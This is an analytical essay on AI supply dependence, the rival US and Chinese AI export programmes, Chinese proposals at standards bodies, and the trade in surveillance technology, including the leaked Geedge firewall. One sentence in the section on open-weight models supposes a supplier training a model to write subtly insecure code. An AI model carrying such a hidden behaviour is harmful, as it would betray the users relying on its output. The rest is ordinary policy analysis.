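With the cloud service, the ministry's main protections are a contract and the threat to leave. If the data centre is on local soil, the government can also use its police and courts. It can inspect the building, seize the machines, and require that local citizens hold the administrator accounts.

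A foreign supplier remains subject to its own government's laws even when it stores data in the customer's country. Under a 2018 law, American companies must hand over data that a US court validly orders them to produce, even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent, although he said this had not happened. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and they have no independent court in which to challenge its demands.

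A builder can also keep secret access to what it builds. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and Le Monde reported in January 2018 that computers there had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, and African Union officials also publicly dismissed it. But according to Le Monde, the organisation had bought its own servers and begun to encrypt its communications.

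A supplier has the least control when a ministry runs an open-weight model on local machines. The supplier may have trained the model to avoid certain subjects or, in the worst case, to write subtly insecure code, and the ministry might not notice. But the supplier can't change the ministry's copy in response to events, such as by banning the slogan of a new protest. The ministry would still need chips, which most countries would have to buy abroad.

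This is a problem for the harmful scenario in Anthropic's *2028*, in which Washington fails to act and Chinese data centres give Beijing "significant influence". Chinese AI wins customers in that scenario partly through "on-prem flexibility", meaning that buyers can run it on their own premises. But buyers who do so with their own staff in charge avoid much of the supplier's control. The scenario is more plausible for data centres that Huawei or Alibaba operate themselves, and for customers who depend on those companies for repairs and new chips.

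### The rival export drives

The US government is now trying to get American technology into as many of these systems as it can. In April 2026, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Officials promote the approved packages abroad, and may give them faster export-licence reviews and help finding finance. An official quoted in the agency's press release about the call wanted the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

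Companies had submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports programme when the window closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The department has replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "super intelligence". Salesforce, which leads one of the groups, is a business software company that says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

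After the US government approves an AI export package, a foreign buyer still has to choose it. *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (Axios, March 2026) described the programme's start as delayed and sometimes confused. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If the programme mostly approves such deals, it will add little to the influence that American companies already have.

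American companies have a large influence over the world's digital infrastructure. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and Alibaba had about 4%. Nvidia alone has about 80% of the market for AI chips, according to *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), an essay by a student fellow at Georgetown University. Chinese companies have done better with chatbots. Masoud cites a RAND study which found that Chinese chatbots' share of worldwide use rose from about 3% to 13% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries and countries with closer ties to China, such as Russia. But much of this growth came from one popular app, and people can stop using an app far more easily than a hospital can replace its data centre.

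China's export drive relies mainly on two companies, Huawei and Alibaba. Huawei can supply nearly everything itself, from its Ascend chips and the software used to program them to cloud services and tools for building AI (Yu, 2026, *China's Approach to AI*). Alibaba announced in September 2025 that it would open its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands.

Both companies are short of chips. Imported chips still dominate the most advanced computing inside China, according to Yu. Anthropic cites an estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. If Huawei exported a quarter of that, foreign customers would receive the equivalent of 1% of Nvidia's output. In Anthropic's harmful scenario, China can spare chips for export because its own companies get American ones by licence, smuggling or renting. On that reasoning, tighter US controls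 should also reduce China's exports.

Even small exports can matter a great deal to one country. By the earlier estimate, about 560 chips would be enough to read the messages of 50 million people. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, though the ministry withdrew the statement a day later. A few such deals could make one government dependent on Huawei for repairs, even though they would not make China the world's main supplier.

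### Most stacks are mixed

Few countries would buy everything from one side. ChinAI's Jeffrey Ding calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese stack "fanciful at best". His example is Perplexity, an American AI search company that lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American export programme's rules also allow mixed systems. A package is presumed to be American enough if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is American. A foreign company can sometimes provide the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its home country, but the rules exclude open-weight models from Chinese developers.

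A mixed stack makes it harder for one government to see or censor everything, but it doesn't necessarily make the service safer from a cut-off. If a hospital needs an American cloud, a French model and a Chinese network all to work at once, any of the three suppliers can stop it. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of cutting the hospital off in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of losing the service is then

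1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

which is almost three times the risk from a single supplier. If the hospital instead had three complete systems that could each replace the others, it would lose the service only if all three suppliers cut it off, and the chance would be about one in 8,000. Countries therefore gain protection from substitutes, and may gain none from a mixture of suppliers who are all indispensable.

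### Governments can change suppliers

Several governments have barred or removed suppliers they distrusted. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in 2018. In July 2020 Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of that year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. Germany's operators agreed with the government in 2024 to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

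Governments acted against DeepSeek much faster. Within weeks of R1's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's app blocked, Taiwan and Australia banned it from government systems, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. These measures stopped many people from sending data to China, but they could still use the model through other companies. Perplexity, for example, offered a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. A country can give up a foreign app in weeks if someone else can run the same model, whereas Britain allowed seven years to remove foreign telecom equipment.

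A supplier that uses its power also gives its customers a reason to leave. In 2018 the United States banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE. The company stopped most of its business within weeks, and Washington lifted the ban only after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine and replace its leadership. The ban worked, but Farrell and Newman report that it also seems to have made the Chinese government reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. They argue that the greatest danger to American power over networks is that allies might leave, because European countries control important hubs or could build their own.

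Other countries can use chokepoints too. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes a new era in which the United States faces the kind of pressure it had put on others, and dates it from the trade framework that Washington announced with China in June 2025. China mines and processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Yu notes that Beijing has used this as leverage against the American chip bans. A dominant AI supplier that depended on other countries' materials would have to expect retaliation.

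### What it costs to leave

These objections work best for countries that can afford to switch. A government weighing a supplier's threat would compare the cost of obeying with the loss it expects from refusing:

expected loss = p × (L × T + R)

Here p is the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, L is the damage per month without the service, T is the number of months needed to replace it, and R is the price of the replacement. If p is 50%, L is $20 million, T is 18 months and R is $100 million, the expected loss is $230 million, and the government might accept any demand that would cost it less. If it had prepared a substitute that it could install in a month, the expected loss would fall to $60 million. These figures are invented, but they show that a country can greatly reduce a supplier's leverage by preparing a substitute, even if it never switches.

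Preparation takes money, and even rich countries have struggled to pay for it. In 2020 the US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small telecom companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The companies turned out to need about $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the rest until December 2024. Few poor countries have banned such equipment. China escaped dependence on American internet companies by excluding them and developing its own, but Farrell and Newman note that small states and liberal democracies would find this much harder.

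Poor countries often have little choice of supplier to begin with. Masoud reports that about 30 countries have most of the world's advanced AI computing power, and argues that the others choose suppliers less by ideology than by who offers a loan, trained staff and a system that works on delivery. The essay advocates more US financing, so it isn't neutral, but its argument fits the spread of Huawei's telecom equipment. Loans also make it harder to switch suppliers later, because a government still repaying the loan for one network can't easily buy another.

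Competition between the United States and China gives these governments some bargaining power, since each would like to replace the other as supplier. Open-weight models also strengthen their position. Even so, a government that depends on one supplier for its phone network and data centres will probably agree to small requests, such as blocking an exile group's website. But many governments would see a demand to censor their own opposition as a threat to their independence, while others would already be censoring it.

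Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure will make governments more repressive if they have not already embraced authoritarianism. Their argument is persuasive about how governments choose to treat their own citizens, but it is less reassuring about spying by the supplier's government, which can happen without the host country's agreement, as the NSA showed.

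## Do technical standards and international rules spread censorship?

Mueller and Yoo based their view in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* on a study of technical standards, the published specifications that let one company's equipment work with another's. Many people in Washington believe that China wants to use such standards to build censorship into the internet.

The most important internet standard is the Internet Protocol (IP). It sets the format of the packets in which data travels and of the addresses routers use to direct them. A phone in Lagos can load a page from a server in Oslo because all the equipment between them follows IP.

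### Who writes the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a community of volunteer engineers with no membership fee, maintains the Internet Protocol. It publishes nearly everything it does, and adopts a standard when participants broadly agree and have working software.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Companies can pay to join its standards arm, but only governments make the main decisions, and outsiders can't see the drafts. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, one per country. The two organizations write many AI standards through a joint committee. A draft ISO standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

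None of these bodies can make anyone use a standard. A government can require one by law, and a buyer can demand it in a contract. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are also supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, and ITU standards generally count as international. Otherwise, companies decide for themselves. The ITU backed alternatives to the internet's protocols in the 1970s and the 1980s, but both times the internet's protocols eventually prevailed in the market.

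A technical standard for street cameras, for example, could favour surveillance. It might require every camera to label the people it films by sex and clothing, so a city that only wanted to count cars would end up with footage that police could search. It might make cameras keep recordings for a year by default, and few buyers would change the setting. The company that drafted the standard would probably already sell a compliant camera, so it would win contracts while its competitors redesigned theirs.

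Engineers can also make surveillance easier without meaning to. Under the older version of IP, addresses are scarce and many devices share one, which gives their users some anonymity. IPv6, the newer version, has enough addresses for every device to have its own. In 2006 The New York Times warned that China's enthusiasm for IPv6 could endanger its dissidents. But the standard came from the IETF, whose engineers also designed a way for devices to keep changing their addresses.

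### Huawei's "New IP"

In September 2019, Huawei asked the ITU to start planning New IP, a successor to the Internet Protocol. The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that New IP would "bake authoritarianism" into the internet's foundations.

Routers now forward packets roughly in the order they arrive and drop some when traffic is heavy. Under Huawei's New IP proposal, a packet could carry a "contract" that guaranteed a maximum delay, which would be useful for remote surgery or factory machines. Addresses could also vary in length and refer to content instead of a device. Critics feared that content addresses would make people's requests visible to the network, though Huawei proposed only a format that allowed such addresses.

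The security features caused most of the alarm. A router in the sender's network would check that the sender's address was genuine and attach a code to the packet, and the receiving network would discard packets without a valid code. If too much traffic still arrived, the receiving network could ask the sender's network to cut the sender off. Reporters called this the "shut up command". Huawei said it was meant to stop attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic. Each packet would also carry an encrypted identifier linked to the subscriber's real identity, which only the subscriber's network operator could decrypt.

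Mueller and Yoo accept that a government could abuse these features, for example by sending false requests to silence someone on a foreign network. They also doubt that the identifier would help catch many criminals, because attackers often work through other people's hacked computers.

By July 2020 Huawei had renamed the project and was presenting it as a complement to the existing internet, mainly for industrial networks. In December an ITU study group still declined to take up the work after a "significant number of objections", according to its minutes. A single member state could have blocked the work. The ITU's secretary-general at the time, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese, but he had no power to override the objections.

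### What a new protocol would add

Mueller and Yoo argue that China has little need for New IP, because it already controls its internet using the ordinary protocols. Websites and internet providers need licences, which the state can revoke. All international traffic has to pass through gateways run by state-owned companies. Firms are responsible for what their users post and must register them under their real names. Internet cafés must check identity cards. The authorities can also order a provider to cut off a subscriber.

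Most governments don't have this system, and Mueller and Yoo think New IP would be a poor substitute for it. An identifier in every packet helps the police only if internet providers keep accurate records of who their subscribers are. Where providers already keep those records, the police can usually trace people without the identifier.

Some skeptics doubt that Chinese technical standards would make a free country repressive, because the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. Washington had long expected it to spread democracy, and Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that controlling it would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall.

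The design of a protocol can make censorship easier or harder, even if technology doesn't determine politics. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the IETF declared in 2014 that mass monitoring was an attack on the internet, and it later published an encryption standard that hides more information from the network. In 2020 researchers found that China's firewall was blocking connections that used an experimental extension to conceal which website a person was visiting, evidently because the censors thought it would cause them trouble. A standard that exposed more information would make censorship easier, especially in countries that already have some of the necessary laws.

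Mueller and Yoo also think that Huawei may have had a commercial motive. China's industrial plans called for networks that could run factories, and Huawei would have sold the equipment. This motive is plausible, particularly for the guaranteed delivery times, but a government could still misuse the security features whatever Huawei's motive was.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

Chinese companies have also proposed standards for surveillance equipment. In 2017 the state-owned phone company China Telecom submitted a *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems*, with a first draft of the text. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked documents in which China Telecom, ZTE and the camera maker Dahua proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and for monitoring cities and vehicles. Developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards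 as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reports that Western companies concentrate on bodies such as the IETF, which gives Chinese companies more room at the ITU.

At least one of the ITU's facial recognition projects failed. The ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* records that in March 2020, three months after the leak, the project moved to a slower procedure that the ITU uses for subjects with policy implications and that requires formal consultation with governments. The participants agreed to stop work in April 2021.

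The ITU has advanced other surveillance standards. In December 2022 it approved one for very high-resolution surveillance cameras on 5G networks. Its *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) lists five supporters, all Chinese, including Huawei and Dahua. According to the ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025), a study group agreed on a text about recognising vehicles in surveillance video in October 2025 and sent it out for final comments.

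| Chinese proposal | Body | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New IP | ITU | Member states objected, and the study group declined the work in December 2020 |
| Blockchain system for managing internet names and addresses | ITU | British delegates stopped it in late 2021, in the last stage before approval |
| Longer life for a group promoting additions to IPv6 | ETSI, a European standards body | ETSI let the group expire after strong opposition, which the European Commission reportedly helped to organise |
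| 5G surveillance cameras | ITU | The ITU approved it in December 2022 |

Chinese companies have therefore had some success with standards for products they already sell, and much less with proposals to change how the internet works. The camera standard probably helps Huawei and Dahua win contracts, and it may make surveillance a little cheaper. But it gives the police no new powers, and they can buy the equipment without a standard. Chinese police had already been buying facial recognition for years when the ITU abandoned its project.

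### The Beijing Effect

A government can copy China's rules without waiting for an international body. *The Beijing Effect*, by Erie and Streinz, attributes China's influence over other countries' data rules to a "push" from Chinese technology companies expanding abroad with Beijing's support, and a "pull" from developing countries that want cheap infrastructure and like the idea of "data sovereignty". Data sovereignty means that a state should control the data held on its territory and flowing across its borders. Erie and Streinz studied laws, regulations and company reports, and interviewed people in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020.

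They reject the more common account, in which China exports a ready-made system of digital authoritarianism along with its equipment. That account assumes that China has a single model and that other countries can easily copy it. The controls that Mueller and Yoo describe would be hard to copy because they depend on state-owned networks and on companies that dare not disobey the party.

If China were imposing a model, its closest clients should be the main adopters. If governments copy it for their own reasons, some of China's rivals should copy it too, and some countries should arrive at similar rules independently. Russia passed a law in 2014 requiring companies to store Russians' data inside the country, two years before China passed its Cybersecurity Law. Vietnam, which has a bitter territorial dispute with China, passed a law in 2018 that closely resembles the Chinese one. Both cases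 fit Erie and Streinz's account better, although Vietnamese officials had attended Chinese training on managing the internet, so China may also have had some influence.

The result can be harmful even when governments want it. Vietnamese citizens have to live with their law whether China pressed for it or their own government found it useful. Erie and Streinz add that data sovereignty is an illusion for most developing countries, because companies under the Chinese Communist Party's influence supply so much of the equipment that holds the data. A government that keeps its citizens' data away from the US government may still leave it open to the Chinese government.

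### China's AI diplomacy

Erie and Streinz found that China, unlike the United States and the European Union, had not used legal instruments to shape other countries' data rules directly. With AI, China has begun to build an international organisation. It has also published three policy statements that do not bind other countries: a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for training developing countries in 2024, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025.

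The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) goes further, because its members have signed an agreement. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more soon joined, and the 37 members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, but also Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal. Xi made his offer of open models and training the day after the signing, and China also announced a plan for international AI cooperation centres, as Tan reported.

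In 2025 a Chinese official said that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. It has settled on milder priorities. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, lists them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as training, matching countries with the technology they need, and supporting the UN. A council of members will make decisions, but the organisation had not yet settled its leadership. SESEC considers it an open question whether the members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

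Joining doesn't commit a country to China's side. Georgia signed in July 2026, but it had already signed a European convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. A government can gain training and goodwill from both camps and still write the rules it wants.

In *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) are more worried, warning that China is offering its way of governing AI as a global template while democracies have no convincing alternative. With local experts, they compared how well the AI policies of six major AI powers protect free expression. China came last, behind the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea and India. Chinese rules require generative AI services to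 uphold "core socialist values" and forbid training data that would lead a model to challenge the existing order.

The comparison is good evidence of what China does at home, but the evidence that these rules are spreading is much weaker. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama concede that the 2025 action plan sounds well-intentioned, and they infer the danger mainly from China's domestic record. They name no country that has adopted China's chatbot rules.

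*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes an AI safety benchmark that could spread more easily. Published by a Chinese government think tank, it includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims and historical issues. If another country required imported models to pass a test like this, a foreign company would have to censor its model or give up that market. Wong and Fedasiuk are mainly concerned about American companies' sales, and they stress that the outcome is still open.

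### Would AI dominance change the result?

Each member state has one vote at the ITU, so better AI would not give China more votes. WAICO's 37 members make up only 19% of the ITU's membership. In 2022, a former Huawei executive from Russia lost the election for secretary-general to the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin by 139 votes to 25.

A dominant state could try to buy support with loans or access to its models, but the consensus rule makes that difficult. Suppose that 20 governments would normally object to a surveillance standard, and that the dominant state has a 90% chance of silencing each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that nobody objects is

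0.9^20 ≈ 12%

The ITU's full assembly can occasionally approve a standard by majority vote after a study group has failed to agree, but this almost always concerns matters such as tariffs. A state that repeatedly forced standards through would endanger the ITU's standing under trade rules, and companies could still ignore them. At the IETF, a country with better AI could produce more good drafts and working software, but it would still have to convince the other engineers.

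Dominance would matter much more in the market than in formal standards bodies. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, without a UN vote. China can spread standards through sales too. Its state development banks already lend for digital projects on condition that the borrower uses Chinese-made components, which are built to Chinese specifications.

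A dominant Chinese supplier could, for example, require every AI agent that used its services to carry its owner's verified identity. Foreign companies might comply to keep their customers, and governments everywhere could then more easily trace what people did through their agents. Companies could build software to translate between this system and a more private one, but it would work only if the supplier accepted connections without verified identities.

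## What surveillance and censorship technology has been exported, and who wanted it?

Surveillance equipment already spreads through ordinary sales. In 2015, Huawei supplied Laos with a "safe city" system made up of street cameras, a police control room and software that can pick out faces or number plates. Huawei advertises these systems as a way to fight crime. By 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had counted 73 agreements for these systems in 52 countries.

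### Counting the deals

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of the advanced democracies used it, a larger share than among the most closed autocracies. But Feldstein had only one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and his index records which kinds of technology a country had, not how much it bought or how its police used it.

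*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* starts from Feldstein's sources. It is by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who used the weather to study police AI and protest in China, and its April 2025 version covers deals from 2008 to 2021. They ran software over Feldstein's 1,300 sources, and research assistants confirmed that 313 described an actual sale from one country to another. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in his report and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database.

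In the 1,636 deals recorded, companies from 36 countries sold to customers in 136. China had the most deals, with 250, and the United States had 215. Chinese companies had customers in 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and American companies had customers in 57.

China sells a lot of most things, so its first place could simply reflect its size as an exporter. To check this, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, for which they used UN trade statistics. For each pair of countries and each technology, they asked whether the first country had sold any to the second:

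chance of a sale = β₀ + β₁ × (seller is China) + β₂ × (product is surveillance AI) + β₃ × (both) + controls

After controlling for factors including the size of the exporting and importing economies and the distance between them, China was about as likely as other exporters to sell the technologies compared with surveillance AI. Its chance of selling surveillance AI was 47 percentage points higher than expected from its other exports and those of other countries. The United States had the next largest advantage, which was more than 10 percentage points smaller.

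The comparison is rough, even though its results are given to decimal places. The UN has no trade category for AI, so the economists compared deals that companies had announced with shipments that customs officers had recorded. Some of the "frontier" categories are also very broad, and one includes steam turbines. Deals that companies didn't announce are missing from the data, and American companies might be less likely than Chinese ones to announce sales to autocrats, although China's advantage remained when the economists excluded American exports. They could find a price for only about 5% of deals. Among those, the median price was similar for Chinese and other sellers, at a little over $20 million.

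"Surveillance AI" also covers a lot of ordinary security work. The deals counted include the German company Bosch's equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, and Israeli software that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers. They also include sales to private buyers, because governments often buy through local companies. The count therefore measures how widely the technology has spread, but not how many people it has helped to repress.

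### Why democracies buy more

Beraja and colleagues sorted the buying countries by Polity score, which rates political systems from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). They classed countries scoring 7 or more as mature democracies and grouped the rest as autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
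|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The average mature democracy made more than twice as many deals as the average country in the other group, largely because democracies are richer. The typical mature democracy in the study had an economy about three times as large, and rich countries buy more of almost every advanced technology. A few very heavy buyers also raise the democratic average.

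The results differ when the economists compare countries with economies of similar size, at similar distances from the seller. In that comparison, an autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy a given frontier technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was about half a point. Autocracies import "more" surveillance AI in the sense that they buy about as much of it as comparable democracies do, but less of other advanced technology.

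Autocracies and weak democracies are much more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. Chinese companies made about 26% of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies, against 9% in mature democracies. Relative to their purchases of other Chinese technology, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no tilt toward either group.

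American restraint probably doesn't explain this pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018, which could have left autocracies to Chinese sellers. But American exports leaned further towards democracies before 2018 than over the whole period. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern either, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy.

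### Buying in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls used. In those years they did not buy more surveillance AI from the United States or more of China's other advanced technologies, but they did buy more Chinese weapons. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

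This suggests that some governments buy the technology to control protest. But the estimate is barely statistically significant, and in the simplest version it falls just short. The measure of unrest is also loose, because it comes from a database of 18.4 million events in news reports that includes not only protests and assaults but also milder events such as expressions of disapproval. The governments had not been buying more in the two years before the unrest, which counts against the idea that they were already building up their police. But the data are yearly, so they don't show whether a contract in a turbulent year came before or after the protests. For example, a new president planning a crackdown might provoke protests and order cameras in the same year.

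The economists also studied elections, using an index of whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors were present. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, scores fell further between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s in those that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. A one-standard-deviation difference in purchases was associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 on the index, about as much as these countries typically differ from one another.

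Beraja and colleagues think the cameras and the decline may both result from a ruler's decision to tighten control, and they don't argue that the cameras caused the decline. Their figures support this view. Purchases of American surveillance AI in years of unrest were associated with a decline of similar size, although the estimate was less certain. If the buyer's intentions are the main cause, the seller's nationality should matter little.

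They also report that only one of the 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter ones. This contrast is based on very few countries. If the six consolidated democracies had been scattered at random among the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time, so the contrast is weak evidence that the purchases entrench autocrats.

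In mature democracies, buying Chinese surveillance AI was not associated with any reliable decline in the quality of elections. This fits Yoo and Mueller's doubt that Chinese technology makes free countries repressive. But the index covers only elections, and police can spy on journalists or minorities for years without undermining an election.

### A national firewall for sale

All these deals date from 2021 or earlier, and most of what is known about them comes from announcements. A leak in September 2025 revealed much more about one exporter, Geedge Networks. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018 and became its chief scientist. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, many of its staff came from MESA, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The leak contained about 600 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal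 messages from the company and the laboratory. Journalists and researchers spent most of a year studying more than 100,000 of the documents before the files became public.

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom companies install in their networks. It can detect the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), apps that hide which sites a person visits by encrypting all traffic and sending it through a server abroad. The gateway can't read the encrypted traffic, but it can see the server's address and the size and timing of the packets. Geedge's engineers take popular VPN apps apart to collect these traits. If a user's traffic matches an app's traits, the gateway can block the connection, slow it down or record it.

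The gateway can identify ordinary encrypted websites more easily, because the browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted when it opens the connection. A second program, Cyber Narrator, lets officials search the records, for example to find everyone who has used a VPN. OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* reproduces a longer list of functions compiled by InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory that studied the leak. The list includes tracking phones' locations in real time, analysing the traffic around a protest, giving individuals a reputation score and inserting malware into traffic that passes through the device.

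Geedge's work in Xinjiang, which began in 2022, shows where the product may be heading. There the company tested software that maps a person's contacts from their apps and online groups and raises an alarm when a target enters a certain area, changes SIM card or makes an international call. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) points out that foreign clients could receive functions like these in a software update. The leak doesn't establish that all of those clients have received them.

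InterSecLab found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country that InterSecLab could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, during the Tigray war, and in Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023, two years after Myanmar's generals overthrew its elected government. Geedge and two Chinese government bodies did not respond to questions for The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025).

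### Who runs the system

Geedge's clients decide what to block. Local officials can use the company's application to list which VPNs to allow or forbid, so they don't need its engineers for everyday changes. But Geedge updates the inspection software remotely from China, and Global Voices reports that students at the MESA laboratory received data about internet users in client countries.

Geedge also keeps a database of VPN servers discovered through all its installations, as Tong and Cai describe, so a server exposed in Ethiopia could soon be on a block list in Myanmar. Each new client therefore makes the product a little better for the others. A government that chooses to buy the firewall may also give a Chinese state laboratory a view of its citizens' internet use, which would extend China's surveillance directly into that country.

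It is unclear how far Beijing directs any of this. Geedge has close ties to a state laboratory, and Fang said in January 2024 that the company wanted to take Chinese technology to the world, giving priority to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. But Tong and Cai found no explicit orders from the state in the leak, and little about prices or contracts. A company whose government had already tested its product could want foreign customers for ordinary commercial reasons.

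### What outsiders could measure

Researchers have confirmed that the software works and that China uses very similar software at home. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code and found that parts of the Great Firewall share its quirks, such as an unusual way of generating random numbers. However, Geedge did not build the whole Great Firewall. Only one of its three known devices that send false answers when a browser asks for a banned site's address matched the leaked code, according to Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

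The researchers were unimpressed by the engineering. The programmers had copied code from several other companies and written core parts in a way that makes security flaws more likely, and one update to the collection of app traits had caused a central program to restart. The researchers expect the code to help people who design tools for evading censorship.

The product's effect on internet users abroad is much harder to measure. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million working web domains from the leaked files and tried to reach each one 25 times from inside several countries. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. Of the world's million most popular domains, Pakistan blocked 19,406 and Myanmar 1,713.

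These counts don't isolate Geedge's effect, because Sheffey and colleagues have no comparable measurements from before the systems arrived, and Pakistan had already been blocking websites for years. Much of the blocking may not be political, since 24,219 of the blocked domains came from one leaked list of adult websites. The team also could not test Kazakhstan or Ethiopia. The counts also exclude apps, which may matter more than websites in Myanmar. Global Voices reports that Geedge helped the junta there block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and several VPNs.

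Global Voices also reports that the junta ordered 74 internet shutdowns in 2024, but a government can order a shutdown without special equipment. Justice For Myanmar, a covert group of activists, warns in *Report reveals how China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025) that the system gives the junta new ways to track down and kill civilians. The danger is real, given how the junta treats its opponents, but as of December 2025 Tong and Cai had found no direct evidence that the junta had used Geedge's technology to target activists.

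### Pakistan's many suppliers

Pakistan's internet controls came from at least six countries. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) traces the suppliers of two systems through trade records and the Geedge leak. The Web Monitoring System inspects internet traffic and blocks websites and VPNs. The Lawful Intercept Management System lets the armed forces and the intelligence service use a phone number to obtain its owner's calls, text messages and location.

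| Supplier | Country | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sandvine | Canada | Technology for the first Web Monitoring System, from 2018 |
| Geedge | China | Technology for the second Web Monitoring System, from 2023 |
| ELINC China | China | Servers for the second system |
| Niagara Networks | United States | Hardware that taps fibre-optic cables, used in both web systems |
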